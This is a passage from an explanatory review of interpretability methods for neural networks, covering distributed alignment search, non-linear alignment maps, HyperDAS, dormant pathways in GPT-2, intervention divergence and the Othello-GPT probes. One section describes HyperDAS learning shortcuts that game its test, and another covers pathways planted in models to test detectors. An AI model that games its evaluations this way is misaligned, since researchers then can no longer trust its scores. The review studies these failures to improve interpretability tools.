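Sutter and colleagues then moved to Pythia, a family of language models with saved versions from throughout training. The task was indirect object identification. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name.

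Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task, but those with 31 and 70 million don't. With non-linear maps, IIA was perfect in untrained models of every size. In the two small models, it was somewhat lower after training but still high. This drop is odd for a measure of whether a model implements an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues suggest that activations in small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder to reach.

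In the model with 410 million parameters, they varied the depth of the map and followed it through training:

- A map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. The model itself began to do the task only around step 3,000.
- A map with four layers did almost as well, apart from a dip around step 1,000.
- Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training.
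- The linear map approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

Training therefore seems to reduce how complex a map must be to get a perfect score. This is a fact about the network that IIA alone would not show, because the eight-layer map scores the same before and after training.

The untrained model's perfect score came from an experiment where the test sentences were new but could contain names seen in training. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, no map worked in the untrained model. In the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The maps for the untrained model had apparently learned to trigger particular names, which is one reason to think that requiring maps to generalise could limit the problem the theorem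 raises.

Training these maps was also unreliable. The loss could stay flat for thousands of steps before dropping suddenly. Sutter and colleagues also tested five more versions of the 410-million-parameter model, each trained from a different random start. One had learned the task, but they found no good alignment for it. They blame how they trained the map, which they didn't have the budget to tune extensively.

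### The algorithm that no map could find

The exception was an algorithm for hierarchical equality whose only variable is the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50 percent in the trained network with all three kinds of map, although according to the theorem a perfect map should exist for it too.

Sutter and colleagues found that the network had kept the object's identity, since no two of 1,280,000 inputs had the same activation. The result held in ten repetitions. When they trained the map on the full set of 1,280,000 swaps, IIA stayed below 55 percent even on the training examples. When they trained it on only 1,000 swaps, IIA on those examples exceeded 99 percent. Because the map could memorise a thousand cases but not a million, they conclude that it was too small for the complicated function that the proof describes.

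The distances between activations may explain why the function is so complicated. Among the raw inputs, the closest two that agree on both equalities are about half as far apart as the closest two that disagree. In the first layer, the closest agreeing pair is about 19 times closer together than the closest disagreeing pair, and in the third layer about 45 times. The network squeezes together inputs that it treats alike, so the identities survive only as tiny differences that a map has to magnify greatly.

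This explanation reconciles the experiment with the theorem, but it also makes the experiment less discouraging than the theorem. Even with a fairly powerful non-linear map, the test rejected the hypothesis about the information that the trained network needs least. With the same map, it also accepted "b" and "a or c" in a network built on other variables, so it is not a reliable test. Still, how much spurious structure a flexible map can produce depends on its capacity and on how hard the network has made the information to extract.

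### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, but those who allow every map will find any variable they look for.

It is uncertain how much linear maps miss. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. These shapes are a limited problem for DAS. A circle lies in a plane, so swapping the whole plane moves the day to its new place on the circle. Geiger and colleagues therefore count such cases as multidimensional linear features. Variables that no subspace can isolate, like those in the small recurrent networks, would be a more serious problem. Geiger and colleagues also report the same disagreement in neuroscience, where some researchers think linear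 mappings from brain activity to a model are too permissive and others think they are too strict.

The dilemma matters when the linear and non-linear maps disagree. In networks trained in the ordinary way on the task with a, b and c, the linear score for "a and b" and "b and c" rose in the last two layers early in training and then fell again, while the non-linear score stayed nearly perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may have begun with a simple encoding of these variables and later moved to a more tangled one. But the scores are equally consistent with the network having stopped using the variables while the non-linear map kept constructing them from whatever information remained.

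One compromise is to prefer the simplest map that works. Researchers who used probes argued about the same trade-off for years, because a powerful probe can learn a concept itself instead of reading it from the activation. They proposed measuring how well a probe memorises arbitrary labels, or penalising its complexity. Sutter and colleagues think the debate was never settled, and the same question now arises for alignment maps. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much IIA must improve to justify adding a layer to the map.

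The Pythia results suggest that linear maps are the better guide, because their scores followed the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say that they can't justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. They recommend using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise reporting how IIA changes with the complexity of the map. This is sensible, but a researcher who has no such reason still can't reach a conclusion.

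### HyperDAS and the freedom to choose the site

*HyperDAS* (2025) keeps the swap linear and adds freedom elsewhere. It trains a second network, a hypernetwork, to choose the position and the subspace for each pair of inputs. The researcher still chooses the layer. To change the country of a city, it works like this:

1. The hypernetwork reads a description such as "the country of a city". It also attends to the target model's activations on the base, "Vienna is in", and the source, "I love Paris". From these it computes a vector that encodes the concept.
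2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, along with the option of leaving the base token alone. Here it pairs "nna", the end of "Vienna", with "Paris".
3. It computes another vector, v, and uses it to reflect a shared set of directions as a mirror would. The formula for the reflection is H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv), where I is the identity matrix. Reflection keeps the directions at right angles, so they still span a proper subspace, with 128 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions.
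4. It carries out the DAS swap in that subspace at the paired tokens, and the model answers "France".

Each swap is linear, but the whole procedure is not, because the site and the directions can change with the input. A high score therefore reflects how the hypernetwork sets them as well as the target model's structure.

In its developers' tests on the RAVEL benchmark, with Llama3-8B as the target model, HyperDAS averaged 84.7 on the overall Disentangle score. The previous best method, the version of DAS that also trains for isolation, averaged 76.0.

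The developers also reasoned that if a concept sits somewhere, then reading it and writing it should involve the same place. In the version that scored 84.7, the hypernetwork could treat the base and the source differently. In a symmetric version, they shuffled the order of the two during training to discourage this. The symmetric version averaged only 76.9, which is barely better than the older method. The average hides large differences, as the Disentangle scores for each type of entity show:

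| Entity type | DAS trained for isolation | HyperDAS | Symmetric HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 67 | 82 | 84 |
| Nobel laureates | 75 | 75 | 74 |
| Occupations | 69 | 75 | 68 |
| Physical objects | 91 | 95 | 96 |
| Verbs | 77 | 96 | 63 |

HyperDAS keeps its full improvement on cities under the symmetry requirement, which is evidence in its favor. The average falls almost entirely because of verbs, where the symmetric version scores 63. It could have copied the older method, which reads and writes at the same token and scores 77. The 63 must therefore be at least partly a failure of training, and it doesn't prove that the 96 was spurious. A single symmetric hypernetwork trained on all the entity types together averaged only 54.8. It had learned to do almost nothing, changing the targeted attribute in only 2 to 22 percent of cases.

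### Signs that the search was gaming the test

During development, HyperDAS learned ways to score well without locating the concept. In one type of test, the instruction is to change a city's latitude but the prompt is about its country, so the answer should stay the same. The hypernetwork had access to the attribute named in the prompt, and it learned to intervene only when that attribute matched the one in the instruction. This gives perfect isolation without a separate subspace for latitude. The developers blocked the shortcut by hiding every token from the mention of the attribute onwards.

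Other solutions relied on the way training handles pairings. Choosing a token is an all-or-nothing decision, which gradient descent can't adjust gradually, so HyperDAS trains with weighted mixtures of tokens. An additional loss term pushes it towards pairing each token with only one other. The developers compared three settings of this term on occupations. Without the term, the hypernetwork copied the source's last entity token into most of the base's tokens. When the term was too strong, the hypernetwork blended all the source's activations together, which comes close to writing a new activation from scratch. All three settings scored about 94 percent when mixtures were allowed, but only the moderate setting held up once the developers forced the pairings to be one-to-one.

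The scores did not distinguish between three quite different interventions at different sites. The one-to-one test ruled out two of them by imposing a further assumption about what a good answer looks like, that a concept moves from one token to one token. This is a reasonable guess about language models, but HyperDAS did not discover it.

Some of the sites it chose are also strange. For cities with three-token names, the version without the symmetry requirement read the attribute from the last token of the name in at least 95 percent of cases, but wrote it to the second-to-last. The model may store the attribute at both tokens. Or writing to the second-to-last token may be an effective way to influence the answer, whether or not the model stores the attribute there.

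The same doubt arises in the deep layers. At layer 15, where the scores peaked, HyperDAS mostly wrote to the city's name, as earlier research would predict. At layer 29, it often wrote to punctuation in prompts formatted as computer data, such as an opening curly bracket. Nobody had known these tokens to store attributes. HyperDAS still read from the city's name in the source, so its choice of the bracket shows only where an edit works. If the model does gather information about the city at the bracket, this is the kind of discovery an automated search is meant to make. But HyperDAS can't show whether the model does this, because it would choose the bracket either way.

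### How good the safeguards are

The developers acknowledged that HyperDAS might steer the target model instead of interpreting it, and several of their precautions help prevent this. The new values come from a real source input, as in DAS, and the subspace is small and linear. The pairings are one-to-one at evaluation, and the hidden tokens block the shortcut.

An ablation that removed the subspace from the method is also reassuring. HyperDAS then had to swap entire activations at the sites it chose, and it changed the targeted city attribute in less than 1 percent of cases. Choosing sites cleverly therefore can't produce the result without a suitable subspace.

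The vectors v that HyperDAS computed for different attributes formed separate clusters, and those for latitude and longitude were very similar. Its developers suggest that the clusters may explain how it keeps attributes apart. But the clusters are limited evidence about the target model, because the hypernetwork computes v partly from a written description of the attribute. The vectors might cluster by attribute even if the target model didn't separate the attributes.

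The larger weakness is that most of the safeguards were designed to block a specific trick the developers had noticed. They noticed the shortcut because it ruined training for isolation, and the mixtures because the scores collapsed under one-to-one pairing. They would have had no such warning of a trick that kept scores high on the final test. The developers report no run on an untrained model, where a high score would have exposed such a trick. The test prompts were new, but the training data included all 3,552 of the benchmark's cities. The maps for untrained Pythia depended on familiar names, and the city scores for HyperDAS could likewise depend partly on what it learned about particular cities.

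## Interventions that use pathways the network normally leaves inactive

A linear swap cannot hide a lookup table as a flexible map can, but it can still produce the predicted output in the wrong way. It may activate a dormant pathway, a part of the network that can affect the output but stays inactive on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens and argued that it is probably common in language models. The developers of DAS replied that these pathways are real features of the network and that the paper should not call them an "illusion".

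### A swap through a silent unit

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that returns its input, a number x, unchanged. Its three hidden units have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second activation plus the third.

- The first unit copies the input, but nothing downstream reads it.
- The second unit is always 0, although the output would respond if it changed.
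- The third unit copies the input, and the output copies the third unit.

On ordinary inputs, then, the third unit does all the work. Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5. Swapping the third unit turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Swapping only the first unit, or only the second, leaves the output at 1. But a swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units, goes like this:

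1. The base's coordinate along the direction is 1/√2 and the source's is 5/√2, so the difference is 4/√2.
2. Multiplying this difference by the direction gives a change of (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding the change to the base gives the activation (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so this direction has an IIA of 100 percent. Yet the third unit still holds the base input's value, 1. The swap took the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and wrote half of it into the second unit, whose value the output doubles.

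An interchange intervention normally can't use the second unit, because that unit never varies on real inputs, but mixing it with a unit that does vary makes this possible. Makelov and colleagues also proved that an equal mix of the disconnected and dormant directions is the most effective. If the learned direction makes an angle α with the disconnected one, the change it produces along the dormant one is proportional to cos α × sin α, which peaks at 45 degrees. A search for larger effects will therefore tend towards such a mix wherever it is available.

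### The same pattern in GPT-2

This can happen in many places in a transformer. Each layer adds its results to the residual stream, a running total that all later layers can read. In the small language model GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer (the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately) expands the stream's 768 numbers into 3,072 hidden units, and an output matrix then shrinks these back to 768. The hidden space therefore has a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, called the matrix's null space, that has no effect on the layer's output. Directions in this subspace can act like the first unit in the small example.

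The task was indirect object identification, which Sutter and colleagues later used with Pythia. The model should complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. In layers 7 and 8, a few attention heads, which move information between positions, write a signal that records whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers read the signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

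Makelov and colleagues trained two DAS directions for the position of the repeated name, one in this MLP's hidden units and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the percentage of the model's log-odds preference for the correct name that each swap removed. At 100 percent, the model favours neither name on average. Above 100 percent, it favours the wrong name, as the hypothesis predicts.

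| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the component that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

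Intervening on the direction in the MLP lowered the odds for the correct name from about 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the component of the direction that cannot, by itself, affect anything downstream. Replacing the whole MLP activation even slightly increased the model's confidence in the correct name.

The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Later components read every direction of the stream, so the stream has no true null space. Makelov and colleagues instead used the directions that three name-copying heads ignore. They also worked out, without DAS, which direction shifts those heads' attention most between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. On this task, only the heads that produce the position signal wrote to the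 learned direction.

Memorisation does not explain the MLP result, because Makelov and colleagues tested both directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template that were absent from the DAS training data. The result also does not depend on using a single direction. A 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP removed 62 percent of the preference, but only 17 percent once they separated out the null-space components.

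Makelov and colleagues then repeated the search on an MLP with random weights. To keep the model working, they left the real MLP in place and added only the change that a swap produced in the random one. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than before. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so the direction must depend on where the MLP sits in the network. Its hidden units pick up the position signal from the residual stream whatever its weights are, and its output matrix can write to almost any direction that later heads read. They therefore expect such a direction in nearly every MLP that lies between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it.

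### What this implies for fact editing

Hase and colleagues found that ROME, a method for changing a fact in a language model, works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Dormant pathways may also explain this result. ROME changes the output matrix W of one MLP layer to W + abᵀ. The vector b responds to the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the layer then adds a to the stream to produce the new answer.

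Makelov and colleagues showed that for every swap along one direction in an MLP, there is an edit of this form that has the same effect on the layer's output at the same token. They also approximated ROME's edits in the larger model GPT2-XL with interventions along single directions, and got a close match in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the null-space component, these interventions stopped working, raising the probability of the new fact by less than a thousandth of the possible amount.

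An edit can insert a new answer through a layer that had no part in recalling the old one, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the layer stored the fact. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to change the fact.

Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to swap facts directly, so that GPT2-XL would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These swaps often succeeded, but they failed without the null-space component. Replacing the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

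### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) first object that the test of removing the null-space component would classify the third unit of the small network as an illusion, even though both sides regard that unit as faithful. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), so everything perpendicular to that direction is null space. Removing the null-space component of the unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

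The figure of 1.8 comes from using (0, 0.4, 0.2) without rescaling it, although the formula for a swap assumes a direction of length 1. A swap along the rescaled direction gives exactly 5, so the third unit, which is the faithful one, passes. Wu and colleagues say instead that rescaling would make this unit look even worse. But after rescaling, the mixed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes as well, because removing its null-space component leaves the same direction. Without rescaling, the mixed direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the third unit's 1.8. Neither version of the test can tell the two apart in a network whose output depends on only one direction. The MLP in GPT-2 can write in up to 768 directions, so the test has more directions to use there.

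The reply also argues that activations vary from input to input only in some directions, and that there is no reason to expect those directions to avoid the null space. A faithful distributed representation will therefore usually have some null-space component, and removing it will usually make the intervention less effective. This seems right, and it means that a drop after the removal is weak evidence by itself. But the argument does not explain why replacing the whole MLP activation failed. If the later heads got the position signal from this MLP, replacing all of its values with the source's should have changed that signal.

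The MLP may hold two position signals that normally cancel, with the DAS swap changing only one of them. The measured effects are consistent with this. Swapping the DAS direction removes 46.7 percent of the preference, while swapping the whole layer adds 8 percent. Since the effects of perpendicular parts roughly add up, swapping the other directions would add about 55 percent. Makelov and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely because the same near-perfect cancellation would have to occur in almost every MLP between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. The experiment with random weights supports their view.

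Makelov and colleagues themselves raise a deeper version of the objection. If we rotate the hidden layer of the small network so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes a unit, this unit carries the input to the output, and the old third unit becomes a mix of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Wu and colleagues compare this to the function x − x + x, which copies its input in two different ways. Mathematically, neither description is truer than the other. Makelov and colleagues answer that in a real transformer the rotation would have to mix the MLP's hidden units with the residual stream, and that these components have different functions. That is a reasonable defence for GPT-2, though it assumes that heads and layers are the right units for an explanation.

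### The dispute over training and evaluation

Wu and colleagues also argue that the reported illusions come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and scored their interventions. They consider an IIA of 4.2 percent a failure to find anything, since the model does the task correctly more than 90 percent of the time. When they repeated the experiment, they got an IIA of about 4 percent in the MLP and 70 percent in the residual stream. The two groups therefore agree on where the position signal is, and a researcher who relied on IIA would not have placed it in the MLP.

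They also distrust the measure based on log odds. If a model's probability for the correct name falls from 50.5 to 50.25 percent, the measure counts this as removing half of the model's preference, though its behaviour hardly changes. The warning is fair in general, but it applies less to GPT-2, which preferred the correct name by about 33 to 1. IIA, by contrast, can miss real effects when several components share a job, because changing one of them may never be enough to flip the answer. In the reply, no single attention head in layer 8 had an IIA above 0 percent, although the layer's attention output as a whole reached about 48 percent. By IIA alone, each of those heads would look as irrelevant as the MLP.

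The choice of loss probably contributed too. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to maximize the difference between the names, which, like cross-entropy, rewards ever larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS with cross-entropy produces effects even at sites where replacing the whole activation has no significant effect. Still, a direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation does not necessarily use a dormant pathway, since the apparently faithful direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole stream (140.7 versus 123.6 percent).

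The objection to the fact swaps is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The hypothesis under test amounted to "return the source's answer", which many directions could satisfy, so the swaps provide little evidence about how GPT2-XL recalls facts. The objection does not affect the comparison with ROME, because an edit is meant to change a single fact. Nor does it affect the experiment on names, which used new names and a new template.

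Potts, who co-wrote the reply, was more conciliatory in 2026. Potts still held that the structure is mathematically real, but thought the main disagreement was over whether it matters, which Potts called a difficult philosophical question. A pathway that no input can activate might be like a talent for opera that a person could show only under physically impossible conditions.

On this view, a dormant pathway exists in the network's weights, but the network doesn't compute with it. The network would respond as the swap shows, so the pathway is useful for control. But a researcher who says that GPT-2 uses it to track the position of a name is wrong about ordinary inputs. How relevant the pathway is depends on which inputs count as ordinary. No input can change the second unit in the three-unit network, but Makelov and colleagues checked GPT-2 on sentences built from a few templates, and some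 unusual text might activate the pathway they found.

### Why swaps leave the natural region

No input in the small example produces the activation (3, 2, 1), since every input gives (x, 0, x). This suggests looking for problems by measuring divergence, the distance between the activations an intervention produces and those ordinary inputs produce. Grant and colleagues showed that some divergence is almost unavoidable.

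Their simplest proof assumes that the ordinary activations for one class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The base is (0, r) and the source is (r, 0), both on the disc's edge. Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41 percent farther than the edge.

The full theorem covers regions of any shape in any number of dimensions. Swaps always stay inside a region only if it contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. Among shapes without dents or holes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. The same reasoning applies to DAS in its rotated coordinates. The theorem guarantees that some swap will leave any region that fails this condition, but it doesn't establish how many swaps do or how far outside they land.

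To see what happens in practice, Grant and colleagues measured three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with its own reconstruction of it. They used one trained on layer 25 of the same model.
- For Boundless DAS, they repeated the price-range experiment of Wu and colleagues.

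Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance, which treats each set of activations as a pile of earth and measures how far, on average, the earth would have to move to turn one pile into the other. As a baseline, they compared ordinary activations with each other. All three methods produced more divergence than the baseline, even though such methods can change behaviour with high accuracy. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the conclusions of earlier studies wrong.

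### Harmless and harmful divergence

Some divergence has no consequences. If W is the next weight matrix and v lies in its null space, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the activation h has no effect on the rest of the network. Divergence can also be harmless along a direction the network uses. Suppose the downstream computation depends only on a coordinate's sign. A swap might then pair a coordinate of 1 with other values that normally occur only alongside a 4, but the network's behavior would not change because both numbers are positive.

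Grant and colleagues point out that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A divergence that cancels out within a layer is harmless to a claim about the layer's output, but it could mislead someone studying the individual weights. They therefore think no complete list of harmless divergences is possible.

Their example of harm is a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It receives an activation of four numbers, (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄), and computes three hidden units, each of which outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

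- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a₁ + 0.25a₂ + 0.5a₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, a₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two ordinary activations. Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so mean-difference patching adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to turn a class B activation into a class A one.

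| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches flip the class from B to A. With B1, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which no ordinary input activates. With B2, it comes from unit 1, and the hidden units take the same values as they do for A1. The two cases cannot be distinguished by their outputs or by divergence, since both patched activations lie about 0.87 from the nearest ordinary one.

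Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest point between the ordinary activations of the target class and checking whether the flip persists. For B1 that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the score is 0 and the flip disappears. But B2 moves to the same point, so the check also rejects a flip that used an ordinary unit. This happens because the point, which is the average of the two A activations, does not count as an A. They also recommend looking directly at which hidden units switch on, and this does distinguish the two patches.

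An intervention can also have side effects that a test misses. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a signal from the context that favours it. After the patch to B1, the network answers A when the signal is weak but switches to C when it exceeds 0.75. Without the patch, the threshold for switching is at least 1.25. A researcher who tested only weak signals would think the patch had simply turned a B into an A. Researchers can't feasibly test every context in a real model.

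### A loss that keeps activations close to natural ones

Grant and colleagues try to reduce the risk by training DAS with an additional term, the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, the high-level causal model determines which value every variable should have afterwards. The researcher collects ordinary inputs that have those values and averages their activations to get a target. In the arithmetic task, a swap that should leave a multiplier of 2 and an inner sum of 3 could take its target from 2 * (2 + 1) and 2 * (1 + 2). If ĥ is the activation after the swap and t is the target, the loss is

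½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t)

This loss term falls as the two activations get closer and point in more similar directions. A weight sets how much the term counts relative to the usual DAS loss.

In the price-range experiment, small weights on the new loss reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In a second experiment, a small network sorted artificial activations into ten classes. The activations had two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. Grant and colleagues trained with the new loss alone and applied it only to the subspaces that represent variables. The divergence along the two meaningful dimensions was 0.032 with the usual DAS loss and 0.007 with the new one. IIA on held-out classes rose from 99.7 to 99.9 percent.

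A further experiment tested whether alignments would transfer from classes that lie close together to classes that lie further apart, and the reverse. Alignments trained with the counterfactual latent loss transferred better than those trained with the usual loss. Over 30 training runs, alignments with more divergence in training had lower interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the new classes (R² = 0.73).

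This correlation is encouraging, but the effect is small. At the fitted slope of −0.34, a 0.025 drop in divergence, the size of the improvement in the previous experiment, would correspond to a gain in IIA of less than one percentage point. The 30 runs also cover only three versions of the loss, each with five random seeds and two sets of classes. The new loss may have improved transfer for another reason, such as its targets giving the search more information about where each class lies.

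### What low divergence does not guarantee

Grant and colleagues say that reducing divergence does not rule out dormant pathways. The loss penalises harmless and harmful divergence alike, and a small harmful change may survive. Its targets are averages, and in the network with classes A and B, the average of two A activations is not an A. The method also requires ordinary inputs with the right combination of values. These were rare in the price-range data, so Grant and colleagues had to generate them.

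Another limitation of the loss is that its targets depend on the researcher's categories, because the high-level causal model determines which activations are grouped together. If those categories are wrong, the loss pulls the swapped activations towards averages that may not correspond to anything the network represents.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether divergence can at least identify the interventions that succeed for the wrong reason. They planted pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed later layers into an unusual state. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to find which successful interventions depended on them.

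Each detector's score is how often it ranks an intervention that worked through a planted pathway above a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest ordinary activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the interventions that worked through planted pathways usually looked more natural than the genuine ones. This distance measure never scored above 0.62 on any task. Grant and colleagues had proposed a different test, which adds the unnatural part of an activation to ordinary activations and looks for a change in output. Its score ranged from 0.23 in one setting to 0.87 in another.

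These results cast doubt on simple automatic checks. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library that flags a patch as harmful if the activation is far from the usual distribution and the patch has a sizeable effect. A faithful intervention can easily meet both conditions, and a patch that succeeds through the wrong mechanism can produce activations too close to the usual distribution to be flagged.

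Liu and Chen had more success looking further downstream. Their detector reruns the intervention while keeping each later MLP neuron within its range on ordinary inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version partly restored the score in some settings but not others.

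The experiments also show that DAS readily uses a dormant pathway when one exists. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways worked by pushing neurons out of range, they supplied most of the decision in 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes. These interventions were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had recommended running DAS because no earlier component can bypass it. Following that advice does not stop DAS from using dormant units in later layers. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity downstream cut the share of successes that depended mostly on the planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent.

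Liu and Chen built these pathways to be effective, so the figures do not measure how common dormant pathways are in unaltered models. To estimate that, they ran their detector on the original models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found more when they barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. About 30 percent of its successes at the last token on a grammar task then depended on unusual downstream activity. That search was designed to provoke false successes, so ordinary DAS probably has fewer. However, all of these counts could be too low, because the detector often misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range.

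## Cases where the network's categories differed from the researchers'

An intervention can work through a network's ordinary computation even if researchers have mislabeled what it changes. By studying a few small networks closely, researchers have found such errors and replaced categories that seemed natural to people with ones that fit the networks better.

### Black and white discs in Othello-GPT

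In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, with no rules or description of the board, and had to predict a legal next move.

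The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a second version had an error rate of only 0.02 percent even though its training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27 percent on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time on the network's best layer, compared with about 25 percent on random weights. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

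The researchers also tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board state that their probe decoded. They adjusted the network's activations by gradient descent until the probe decoded a board with one square changed, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the intervention reduced the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.68 to 0.12. Over another 1,000 positions, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. By the usual standards of the field, this was strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the colour of each disc.

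Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suspected that such powerful techniques were hiding something simpler. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recounts that the clue came from neurons that fired on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. Because the players alternate, its response is consistent if the discs are labelled by whose turn it is instead of by colour. It always responds to the opponent's disc on D1 and the current player's disc on E2.

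In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes with the new labels. The table gives the accuracy of each kind of probe in its best layer. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game scores 61.8 percent.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
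| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The interventions became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues just added the "mine" direction for a square to the activation at each layer to turn the opponent's disc there into the current player's. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the older method. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the older method.

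### What was right in the first analysis

A linear probe for black and white had to fail. Suppose the activation holds two values for an occupied square. The first is +1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when the two values are equal and white when they differ, and no linear function of the two values can separate those cases.

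A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the two values plus a constant. The weighted values cancel when we add the scores for the two black cases or for the two white cases, so both pairs have the same total. Therefore, no linear probe can score both black cases above both white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two values nonlinearly, and Nanda guesses that the original probe learned to do this.

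In the first analysis, Li and colleagues claimed that Othello-GPT tracks the board and that its predictions depend on what it tracks. Both claims still hold. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of labels. The mistake was to infer from the failure of a linear probe that the representation was non-linear. The non-linearity most likely came from translating the network's categories into black and white.

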